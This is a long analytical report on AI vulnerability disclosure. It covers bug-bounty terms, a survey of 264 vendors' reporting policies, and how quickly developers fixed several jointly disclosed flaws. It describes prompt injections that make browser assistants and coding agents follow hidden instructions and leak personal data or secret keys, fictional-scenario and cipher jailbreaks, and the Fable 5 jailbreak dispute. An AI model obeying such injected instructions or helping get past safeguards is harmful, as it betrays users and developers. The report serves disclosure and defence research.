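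Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They object to confidentiality agreements that also cover a general description of a flaw after it has been fixed. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, which shows that looser terms are possible.

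Strict terms may also drive away people who would otherwise report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Hacker News comments about OpenAI's biology bounty, most of them critical. One commenter found the agreement "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away.

### The report to SpaceXAI, and the fear of liability

People who report an attack outside a bounty program depend on the developer reading their email. SpaceXAI's bounty program excludes problems with its models and directs people to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025 and says he received only an automated reply.

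By contrast, the Future of Life Institute notes that SpaceXAI usually triages conventional security reports within about a day and resolves them within about three weeks, based on figures from spring 2025. This suggests that SpaceXAI could have answered the email if it had treated it like a conventional security report. However, it may have read the email and changed its safeguards without replying.

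Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain this kind of silence. If a company documents a danger in its model, people the model harms could later use the document to show negligence. Legal scholars warned of this in 2024, writing about records of risk in general. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position.

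OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted less liability, but not that any company ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring a report wouldn't erase the record of it, because the sender keeps a copy. An overworked safety team or an unread inbox would explain the lack of a reply just as well.

People who report attacks face legal risks, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's rules of use. Many security programmes offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Meta's *Terms & conditions* offer one only to people who comply fully with the bounty's terms, and Meta alone decides whether they have. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, so someone who tests for them can't be sure of that protection.

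### The policies of 264 companies

The companies discussed so far are among the biggest, but Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied a much wider group in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, including model developers, makers of AI applications and data science platforms. They then searched company websites, bounty platforms and web search results for any policy on reporting flaws.

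The researchers found 168 sets of policies or contact details, and 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. They split what those 48 had written about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team also traced 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and August 2025.

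| Position on AI flaws | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to report them, or which ones count | 46 | 17% |
| Has a reporting channel but does not mention them | 115 | 44% |
| Has no reporting channel | 96 | 36% |
| Explicitly refuses them | 7 | 3% |

The first group includes companies that direct people to a separate channel without a reward, as OpenAI did at the time. Even companies that discuss AI flaws seldom welcome jailbreaks. Only 11 policies mentioned them, and three of those accepted them. That is 27% of the policies that took a position, but about 1% of all the vendors. Companies were much more willing to hear about prompt injection:

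| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Developers are probably more likely to hear from outsiders about a new injection than about a new jailbreak, because an injection can harm a company's own customer, while the user who carries out a jailbreak wants it to work.

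Model developers did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms, and 48% mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. Many applications run on another company's model, so a researcher who breaks one may not know whose model it uses, and the application's maker may have no channel for receiving the report and passing it on. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers forward reports or say which models they use.

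The study examines written policies, not how companies handle reports. For instance, the coding company Cursor had patched a prompt injection even though its policy didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues also couldn't examine private bounty programmes, and their data ends before OpenAI opened its public safety programme. About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding, but this is little help to someone reporting a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

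### Public posts and competitions

Many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Any developer can learn from these posts, even one with no reporting channel, but attackers can read them too. Anthropic's bounty programme encourages people to report jailbreaks that are already circulating.

Public competitions are a more organised source. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its test attacks from 19 public red-teaming contests and reports how well 54 models resist chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, so a developer could learn from the published scores that its model is weak, but not exactly which attacks succeeded.

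Some organisations also run bounties on models they didn't build. 0DIN lists models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and others, and has a category for jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak of Gemini or Muse Spark may therefore be able to report it to 0DIN, even though the developers' own bounties exclude such jailbreaks. The developer benefits only if 0DIN passes the report on.

### What rival developers tell each other

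In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Bounty terms bar participants from sharing their findings, but Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle share those findings with other members under this agreement.

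Sharing is voluntary, though, so a company can sign the agreement and contribute very little. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. Its members would benefit from such protections, but the request suggests the existing ones leave companies hesitant to share.

The public knows little about how members have used the agreement. In its progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including "jailbreak repositories", and that this helped them improve safety. The update doesn't include the number of jailbreaks shared or how quickly members warned each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much companies use the channel.

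The agreement covers only the Forum's members, six large American companies that its executive director named in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). It excludes SpaceXAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and all smaller companies, and gives members no way to warn them about an attack that also works on their models. None of the five companies named here has a public bounty that covers jailbreaks either.

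## What happened when many developers were told of the same flaw?

When a researcher reports the same flaw to several developers, outsiders can compare the responses more fairly than if each company had faced a different problem. These joint disclosures are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on response times, though the control is weak because the products differ and the reports don't always go out on the same day. But the dates usually come from the people who sent the reports rather than the companies.

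Five cases from 2025 and 2026 include enough detail to compare. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could work out what a user was discussing with a chatbot. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that worked on most of the large chatbots. It was published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre sponsored by the US government that passes reports of flaws to the companies affected. Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, described a prompt injection against the AI assistants in web browsers. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces security engineer Aonan Guan's account of a prompt injection against AI coding agents. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that uses ciphers.

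| Flaw | Developer | Date told | Reply | Date of fix | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Leak (leak) | OpenAI | June 2025 | Fixed it | August 2025 | 32–91 |
| | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | June 2025 | Fixed it | August 2025 | 32–91 |
| | Mistral | June 2025 | Fixed it | September 2025 | 63–121 |
| | Microsoft | June 2025 | Rated it moderate and fixed it | October 2025 | 93–152 |
| | Other providers | From June 2025 | Some declined, some never answered | None recorded | – |
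| CERT/CC note (two jailbreaks) | DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | Statement on 27 March | None given | – |
| | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | No statement recorded | None given | – |
| | Meta | 18 March 2025 | No statement recorded | None given | – |
| | X, for Grok | 8 April 2025 | No statement recorded | None given | – |
| | Microsoft | Not given | No entry | None given | – |
| HashJack (prompt injection) | Perplexity | 30 July 2025 | Admitted on 10 October that it had mishandled the report | 27 October (first), 18 November (final) | 89, 111 |
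| | Microsoft | 20 August 2025 | Same day | 27 October 2025 | 68 |
| | Google | 23 August 2025 | Declined on 3 October | None by 25 November | – |
| Comment and Control (prompt injection) | Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | Rated it critical | 25 November 2025 (partial) | 39 |
| | Google | 29 October 2025 | Paid a bounty on 20 January 2026 | None given | – |
| | GitHub | 8 February 2026 | Closed the report, then reopened it | None confirmed | – |
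| Cipher jailbreak | Anthropic | April 2026 | No meaningful reply at first | None given | – |
| | OpenAI | Not given | Thanked the researchers | None given | – |

The dated fixes from all seven developers are for a leak or a prompt injection. No developer has a public fix date for any of the three jailbreaks.

### Whisper Leak

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces while the model is still writing. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from those patterns alone. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about that topic, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms on 17 of the 28 models they tested.

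This is a leak in the service rather than a jailbreak, so a developer can fix it by disguising the size of each piece, without changing the model.

McDonald and Bar Or write in their disclosure section that they notified 28 providers starting in June 2025. That number is probably a slip, because their results cover 28 models on 11 companies' services, and 28 refers to models everywhere else in the paper. They also thank Meta, which hosted none of the models they tested, so they seem to have contacted at least 12 companies. Four fixes would be a third of 12 companies but a seventh of 28.

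Microsoft (2025) named the four companies in its public announcement and praised an "industry-wide response". The paper, however, reports that other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups.

McDonald and Bar Or don't name those companies, but their test results give some clues. Google's and Amazon's models leaked much less than most, so the two companies had less to fix. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Groq and Lambda hosted some of the most exposed models, with scores of 97.6% or higher on a scale where 100% means the classifier separates the topic perfectly. None of the four is on the list of companies that deployed fixes. They may have refused, ignored the report or fixed the problem without telling anyone.

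The paper gives only months, so the intervals in the table are ranges and assume that each company was told in June. OpenAI and SpaceXAI took between one and three months. Microsoft was the slowest of the four, even though its own staff had found the flaw. It hosts many models for other companies, which may have lengthened the rollout, and it had rated the risk as only moderate. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, and Microsoft later adopted the same approach.

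These fixes are also partial. With random text added, the classifier's score on one Microsoft-hosted model fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a small drop matters, because finding one conversation in 10,000 takes a very accurate classifier. In the main test, before any fix, a model on which the classifier scored 93.4% was still vulnerable to an eavesdropper who aimed to catch only 5% of the target conversations. An eavesdropper who tried to catch 10% would have been wrong about 98% of the conversations flagged. McDonald and Bar Or therefore consider attacks on the fixed services impractical for now, though better attacks could change that.

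Microsoft says it directly verified only the fix on its own cloud service. The other three fixes may work just as well, but the evidence for them is weaker.

### Two jailbreaks on eight services

CERT/CC's note VU#667211 describes two jailbreaks and offers the best test of how companies respond to a shared one. The first, called Inception, sets up a fictional scenario and worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, which suggests that the companies shared a weakness rather than making separate mistakes.

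CERT/CC told five companies about the flaw on 6 March 2025 and published it on 25 April, 50 days later. It told Meta 38 days before publication and X 17 days before. Microsoft's Copilot appears among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies contacted.

DeepSeek replied after 21 days. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would continue to improve its safeguards. This reply was substantive, so DeepSeek took at most 21 days to acknowledge the finding. It did not say that it had fixed anything.

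For each of the other six companies, CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement. But it wrote in the same note that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Both can be true only if some companies responded outside the formal record, which is possible because CERT/CC has handled statements that way before. Its January 2025 note on a jailbreak of ChatGPT alone quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the text but has no separate entry for the company.

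If CERT/CC's general claim is correct, some companies had changed their services by the note's last revision on 29 April, within 54 days of the first reports. The note does not show which companies these were, when they acted or whether the changes worked. The six companies without statements may still have acted.

The one formal answer also produced a misleading entry. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although it also describes the technique as having worked on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had disputed how to classify the finding but accepted that it was a jailbreak. The machine-readable version of the note allows only two labels, affected and not affected, and DeepSeek is the only company with either. Anyone who compiled statistics from that file would conclude that DeepSeek was the only safe service.

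CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which may also have made them a low priority. Companies might respond faster to a jailbreak that reliably produced weapons instructions.

### HashJack: three browser assistants

HashJack hides instructions in a link to a genuine website. When the user asks the browser's assistant a question about the page, the assistant may follow those instructions. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported the attack to Perplexity, Microsoft and Google within 24 days of each other in summer 2025 and published a timeline for each company.

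Perplexity took the longest to deploy a fix, 111 days, but most of that time passed before it properly considered the report. Simonovich could not reach the company at first, so after two weeks he filed the report through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bounty reports for other firms. Bugcrowd closed the case five days later because it could not identify any security impact. It reopened the case when he sent more examples, but nothing further happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted that the report had been mishandled and gave it the highest severity rating. Counting from that day, Perplexity deployed its first fix in 17 days and its final one in 39.

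Microsoft acknowledged the report on the day it arrived, confirmed the flaw 23 days later and reported a fix 45 days after that. The companies took about equally long to fix the flaw once they had accepted that it was real. Perplexity took longer overall mainly because it lost 72 days at the start.

Google reproduced the behaviour within two days, sooner than Microsoft confirmed it, but did not consider it a vulnerability. It directed Simonovich to a different reporting programme, which closed his new report after two days as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The attack still worked when he published on 25 November, 94 days after his first report.

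Differences between the products explain some of this. Perplexity's Comet can act on its own, and in Simonovich's tests it sent a user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. The Microsoft and Google assistants did not do this, but they could show false information and harmful links. Microsoft's browser asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Google's often turned the link into a search. Perplexity therefore had the most urgent reason to act. Microsoft and Google faced similar risks from the flaw, but of the two, only Microsoft chose to fix it.

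Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* lists the versions of Comet and Edge that contain the fixes, so other researchers can check them. Simonovich says both browsers' developers reported their fixes, but he publishes no retest results. The same prompts did not work when he tried them on OpenAI's Atlas and Claude for Chrome, so a comparison of repair times leaves out the developers of those products.

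Size alone does not explain the delay at Perplexity. Cato Networks (2026) later reported a different injection to the team behind BrowserOS, a much less well-known browser, in a direct message on Discord. Cato thanked the team for a prompt and professional response. Cato names the fixed version but doesn't give its date, so the fix could have taken up to 131 days.

### Comment and Control: three coding agents

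Many software projects on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, use AI agents to review code or sort reported problems. Guan found that an outsider could post text that made such an agent reveal the project's secret keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* confirms that the attack affected products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The dates in the table come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a secondary account.

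Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and released a fix after 39 days, the shortest exactly dated interval in the table. The fix blocked only one command, and Guan points out that another command does the same job, so this report counts the 39 days as a time to first mitigation. Anthropic also added security advice to the tool's documentation and said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

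Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 after 83 days, but neither account gives a date for a fix.

GitHub closed the report, saying the issue was already known and it could not reproduce the attack. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the case and paid him $500. BestHub's timeline lists a fix on 4 March 2026, 24 days after the report, but the GitHub reply that Guan quotes does not support this. In it, GitHub described a known "architectural limitation" and said it was still exploring ways to restrict access further.

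Guan told the three companies at different times. He found the flaw in Anthropic's tool first and then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test the others. GitHub heard 114 days after Anthropic did, and 75 days after Anthropic released its fix. The case is therefore more useful for comparing what each company decided than for comparing how long their users were exposed.

Together with HashJack, it also shows how much a company's responses can vary. Google declined to fix one injection and paid for another. Microsoft fixed HashJack, while its subsidiary GitHub described a different injection as a limitation of the design. A ranking of companies by speed would depend heavily on which products researchers tested.

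### Reports that led to replies but no fix

The cipher study is a more recent example of a jailbreak report. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual safety researchers at addresses listed on Anthropic's papers. One answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. OpenAI's support staff thanked the researchers and forwarded their findings. Neither company has given a date for a fix.

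Three other studies contacted groups of companies and recorded how many replied:

| Flaw | Companies told | Companies that acknowledged it | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting an application's hidden instructions | 6 platforms | 6 | No effective fix |
| Prompt injection in email agents | 4 makers of agent frameworks | 4 | None at publication |
| | 63 makers of email applications | 18 | None at publication |
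| Misleading the safety classifiers that guard a model | 5 makers of classifiers | 0 | None reported |

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports the highest response rate, with all six companies answering. Alibaba and Baidu rated the flaw as medium severity and gave some bounty acknowledgments. The other four assigned no formal rating. The attack still had no standard or effective remedy after these responses.

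In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), all four makers of agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents, replied to the disclosures, compared with 29% of the application makers. Framework makers may be more used to security reports. The disclosures led to 16 entries in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. A flaw can have a CVE entry before anyone fixes it. The researchers withheld the entry numbers because attackers could have used them to find products that were still vulnerable.

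The silence in the last row is weaker evidence because the companies had a few weeks at most to respond. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) came out in October 2026, the same month the companies received the reports. The paper includes a defence that they could adopt.

Some large disclosures give no dates for individual companies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws over six months in AI coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Every tool he tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers. Repair dates for those tools would be more informative than any case in this section.

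### Are flaws in the service easier to fix?

In each of the dated fixes, the developer could change the software around the model without changing the model itself. OpenAI padded its messages to counter Whisper Leak, and Anthropic blocked a command. Simonovich attributes HashJack to two design flaws, the models' susceptibility to injected instructions and the browsers' practice of passing the whole link to the assistant. A company can change what its browser passes to the assistant even if it hasn't solved the model's susceptibility to injected instructions.

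A jailbreak gives a developer fewer options of this kind, because the forbidden request arrives through the same channel as legitimate ones. The cipher study calls such findings "inherently complex to fix". The prompt-leaking study quotes a similar statement from an OpenAI policy, that safety issues in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". On this view, the table has no dates for jailbreaks because developers had not fully fixed them.

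The gap might also come from the way companies keep records. A software flaw gets a case number, a severity rating and often a payment, each with a date, whereas a company may retrain a classifier without recording any date. Both explanations fit the evidence and are probably partly right. The difficulty of repairing models can't explain every missing date, because companies can often block an attack with a new classifier instead.

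Flaws in the service around a model are not always fixed quickly either. GitHub's flaw was in how its agent ran commands, which is outside the model, and GitHub still had no confirmed fix when Guan published.

### How long does ordinary software take?

*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, provides a baseline using 1,417 advisories sampled from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to release a fix. The programme publishes the date of each report and each release, and such dates are missing for jailbreaks.

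| Group | Median days to fix |
|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative, each year from 2016 to 2026 | 96–119 |
| Zero Day Initiative, latest six weeks (28 fixed cases) | 148 |
| Chrome, outside reports, 2020–2023 | 50 |
| Chrome, outside reports, 2025 | 44 |
| Chrome, outside reports, 2026 | 36–45 |
| Chrome, reports that name an AI system as the finder | 16–26 |

The AI fixes with exact dates took 39, 68 and 111 days (89 for Perplexity's first attempt). Two of the three were slower than Chrome's fixes, but they were mostly quicker than fixes by the companies in the Zero Day Initiative's records. The Whisper Leak ranges overlap with both. Judging by this small sample, AI developers are about as fast as other software companies when they treat a problem as a software flaw and decide to fix it, but the comparison doesn't extend to jailbreaks.

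The Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians are all just below its 120-day limit, which suggests that many companies work to the deadline. The AI cases had no common deadline. CERT/CC published after 50 days, while McDonald and Bar Or waited about five months to give willing companies time to act. Some of the difference in repair times may reflect how long each researcher was prepared to wait.

Both sets of medians also leave out flaws that nobody fixed, and the share left unfixed varies widely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 376 reports from 2019 to 2021, and 93% were fixed. When researchers sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, between 5% and 26% were fixed. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in other ways, such as the validity and severity of what they report. In HashJack and Comment and Control, three of the six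 reports led to a fix with a known date. Six reports are far too few for a reliable rate, but a median based only on those three would make the response look better than it was.

Even in ordinary software, a fix doesn't protect users until the products they use adopt it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that Linux distributions, which package software from many sources, took a median of one day to ship fixes for a set of recently discovered flaws. Some AI companies have been much slower. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf are built on Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome. On 12 October 2025, researchers told both companies that their versions of it had a known flaw. According to BeyondMachines, Cursor called the report out of scope and Windsurf had not replied. The researchers counted 93 other known flaws in the same outdated code.

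Google's handling of HashJack shows that a developer's response depends heavily on its first decision about a report. In 2025, Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days. It took 41 days to decide that HashJack, which affected the assistant in the same browser, needed no fix.

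## How fast have frontier developers fixed jailbreaks of their leading models?

Anthropic announced a fix for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 about three weeks after the model's release in June 2026. Developing the fix may have taken much less time, because the company spent most of those weeks negotiating with the US government over whether the model could return. This case still has more public dates than the jailbreaks that CERT/CC and others reported to several companies at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the published figure is how long testers took to break the model, which was under six hours.

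### Three days from release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict limits on cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer limits, to a small group of partners who defend important software.

The model's abilities help explain why officials worried about a bypass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test based on flaws in an old version of Firefox, without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the most capable Claude on general release, did so in 8.8%.

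| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon warns senior US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government's order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company shuts down both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
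| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Accounts of the day before the order come mostly from unnamed sources. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The two timings are compatible if the 90 minutes came at the end of a longer argument, but the accounts still differ on what officials had told Anthropic.

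According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued in calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. CNAS also writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

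A day is long enough to take a model offline, but probably not to train, test and roll out a new classifier. Anthropic could have tightened its existing classifiers more quickly, but they would then have blocked more harmless work. It had already made them much more cautious than those for any earlier model.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It added that other public models could find them without any bypass.

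By 30 June Anthropic had named some of those models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the order. According to Techzine, she thinks no jailbreak took place, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is everyday work for security staff. More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse the restrictions.

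It was still a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Fable 5 had refused the direct request and the researchers then got much the same work from it by asking differently. Moussouris argues more convincingly that the work was harmless than that the safeguards held.

Officials relied on the reputation of their source, whom Sacks called "a highly credible trusted partner". Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate, although the two companies also compete. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

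Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this report gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence that the technique itself gives them little help. The vulnerabilities were already known, so other models may have come across them in training. Fable 5's advantage would be greatest on flaws that nobody had found, and Anthropic's post describes no test of the technique on those. The company does say that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

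Anthropic's later decisions fit its claim that the behaviour was low-risk. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, though it still blocks exploit development. The government may have lifted the controls either because officials had come to agree with Anthropic or because the new classifier had satisfied them.

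### How long did the fix take?

The shutdown stopped the attack on the public model about a day after Amazon's warning, but building a fix that let the model return took longer.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Release to shutdown | 3 days |
| Amazon's warning to shutdown | About 1 day |
| Amazon's warning to the announcement of the classifier | 19 days |
| Shutdown to the end of the controls | 18 days |
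| Shutdown to Fable 5's return | 19 days |

If Anthropic first heard of the technique on 11 June, it had the new classifier ready within 19 days. Amazon may have told Anthropic before it told the government, so the response could have taken longer. The minimum time is unknown because Anthropic hasn't said when it started or finished training the classifier.

The classifier must have been ready some time before the announcement, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. The talks also covered more than this fix. On 26 June the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, and a better classifier for Fable 5 would have made little difference to that decision, because Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards.

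Fable 5 launched with a separate restriction on work that could speed up the development of rival AI systems. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had changed that safeguard so that flagged requests went to an Opus model instead. This shows that a live safeguard can be changed within days, but the June fix may have taken longer, because training a classifier to recognise a new attack is harder than redirecting flagged requests.

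The conditions were also unusual. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, and its flagship product was offline until the dispute ended. A routine report might get less attention, but its fix would not have to wait for the government's approval.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information the model still provides is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company hasn't published a comparable figure for variants of the technique, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier stops them.

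The government's retest doesn't show how much the new classifier added either. Anthropic says the testers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that assessment covered both the old and new safeguards.

When the classifier blocks harmless coding work, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so most people get a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives, which added to an existing problem. Anthropic had written at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about them.

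Reducing the false positives took longer than building the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Fable 5.1 came out 62 days after Fable 5 returned. Part of the improvement comes from allowing searches for vulnerabilities, so the classifier itself did not necessarily become 60% more accurate.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a larger improvement in August, a cut of about 85% in the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model. Those requests went through a different classifier, and the improvement was unrelated to Amazon's report.

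### No universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak within hours

On 12 June, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Its own teams, private firms and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours in total looking for one. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to get past the launch version's safeguards.

SC Media reports that the institute's first jailbreak worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days of testing, its researchers had extended it to malicious tasks in which the model used software tools over several steps. But they did not get the model to complete a long malicious task from start to finish.

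Both statements can be true because Anthropic reserves the word "universal" for jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of behaviour. The institute's jailbreak worked on some serious requests, but the published description doesn't show that it worked on most kinds. CNAS suggests judging a jailbreak's breadth separately from its depth, meaning whether it keeps working through a long conversation or a long agent task. The institute made more progress on depth in two days than it had in the first few hours, but did not fully achieve it.

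Long tasks are harder to jailbreak partly because the classifiers have more chances to detect the attack. In a test of exploit writing with no attempt to evade them, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. If a hypothetical disguised attack had a 95% chance of going undetected on each turn, and the turns were independent, its chance of going undetected throughout would be about 25% over 27 turns and 0.6% over 100. The turns may not be independent, since a good disguise might work on all of them, but the example shows why a jailbreak that works on single questions may fail when the attacker needs hours of work from the model.

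The institute warned that these were interim results from a short testing period. It cautioned against using the time it took as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Even with those limits, the institute's jailbreak looks at least as serious as Amazon's, because it covered exploitation as well as discovery and extended to multi-step tasks. Anthropic disclosed it and released the model anyway, and the US order came only after Amazon's warning. The case shows how long the jailbreak took to find, but CNAS mentions no fix, so the response time is unknown.

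### GPT-5.5, broken in six hours

In April 2026, two months before the Fable 5 dispute, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CNAS reports that this took less than six hours of red-teaming. By January, Anthropic's red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on the company's newest classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak.

The two figures come from different testers, methods and definitions of success, so we can't conclude from them that OpenAI's safeguards were hundreds of times weaker. CNAS also points to a change in the attacks. In February the institute had published an automated method that improves an attack using only the responses an outsider can see. Developers of hosted models had previously benefited from keeping the models' internal workings hidden from attackers. CNAS describes the method as the start of a period in which jailbreaks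 are easier to find, but doesn't say whether the institute used it on GPT-5.5.

CNAS gives no date for a fix to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did better against prompt injection, but those results can't show whether or when OpenAI fixed the jailbreak.

The US government responded very differently to the two companies. CNAS calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, so GPT-5.5 had faced no such restriction, even though testers had found a universal jailbreak of it. One reason to worry more about Fable 5 was that the UK institute found that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks. A narrow jailbreak of a stronger model might be more dangerous than a broad jailbreak of a weaker one, but officials and companies had no agreed way to compare them.

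### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale, which it published in early July, was meant to provide one. The company developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
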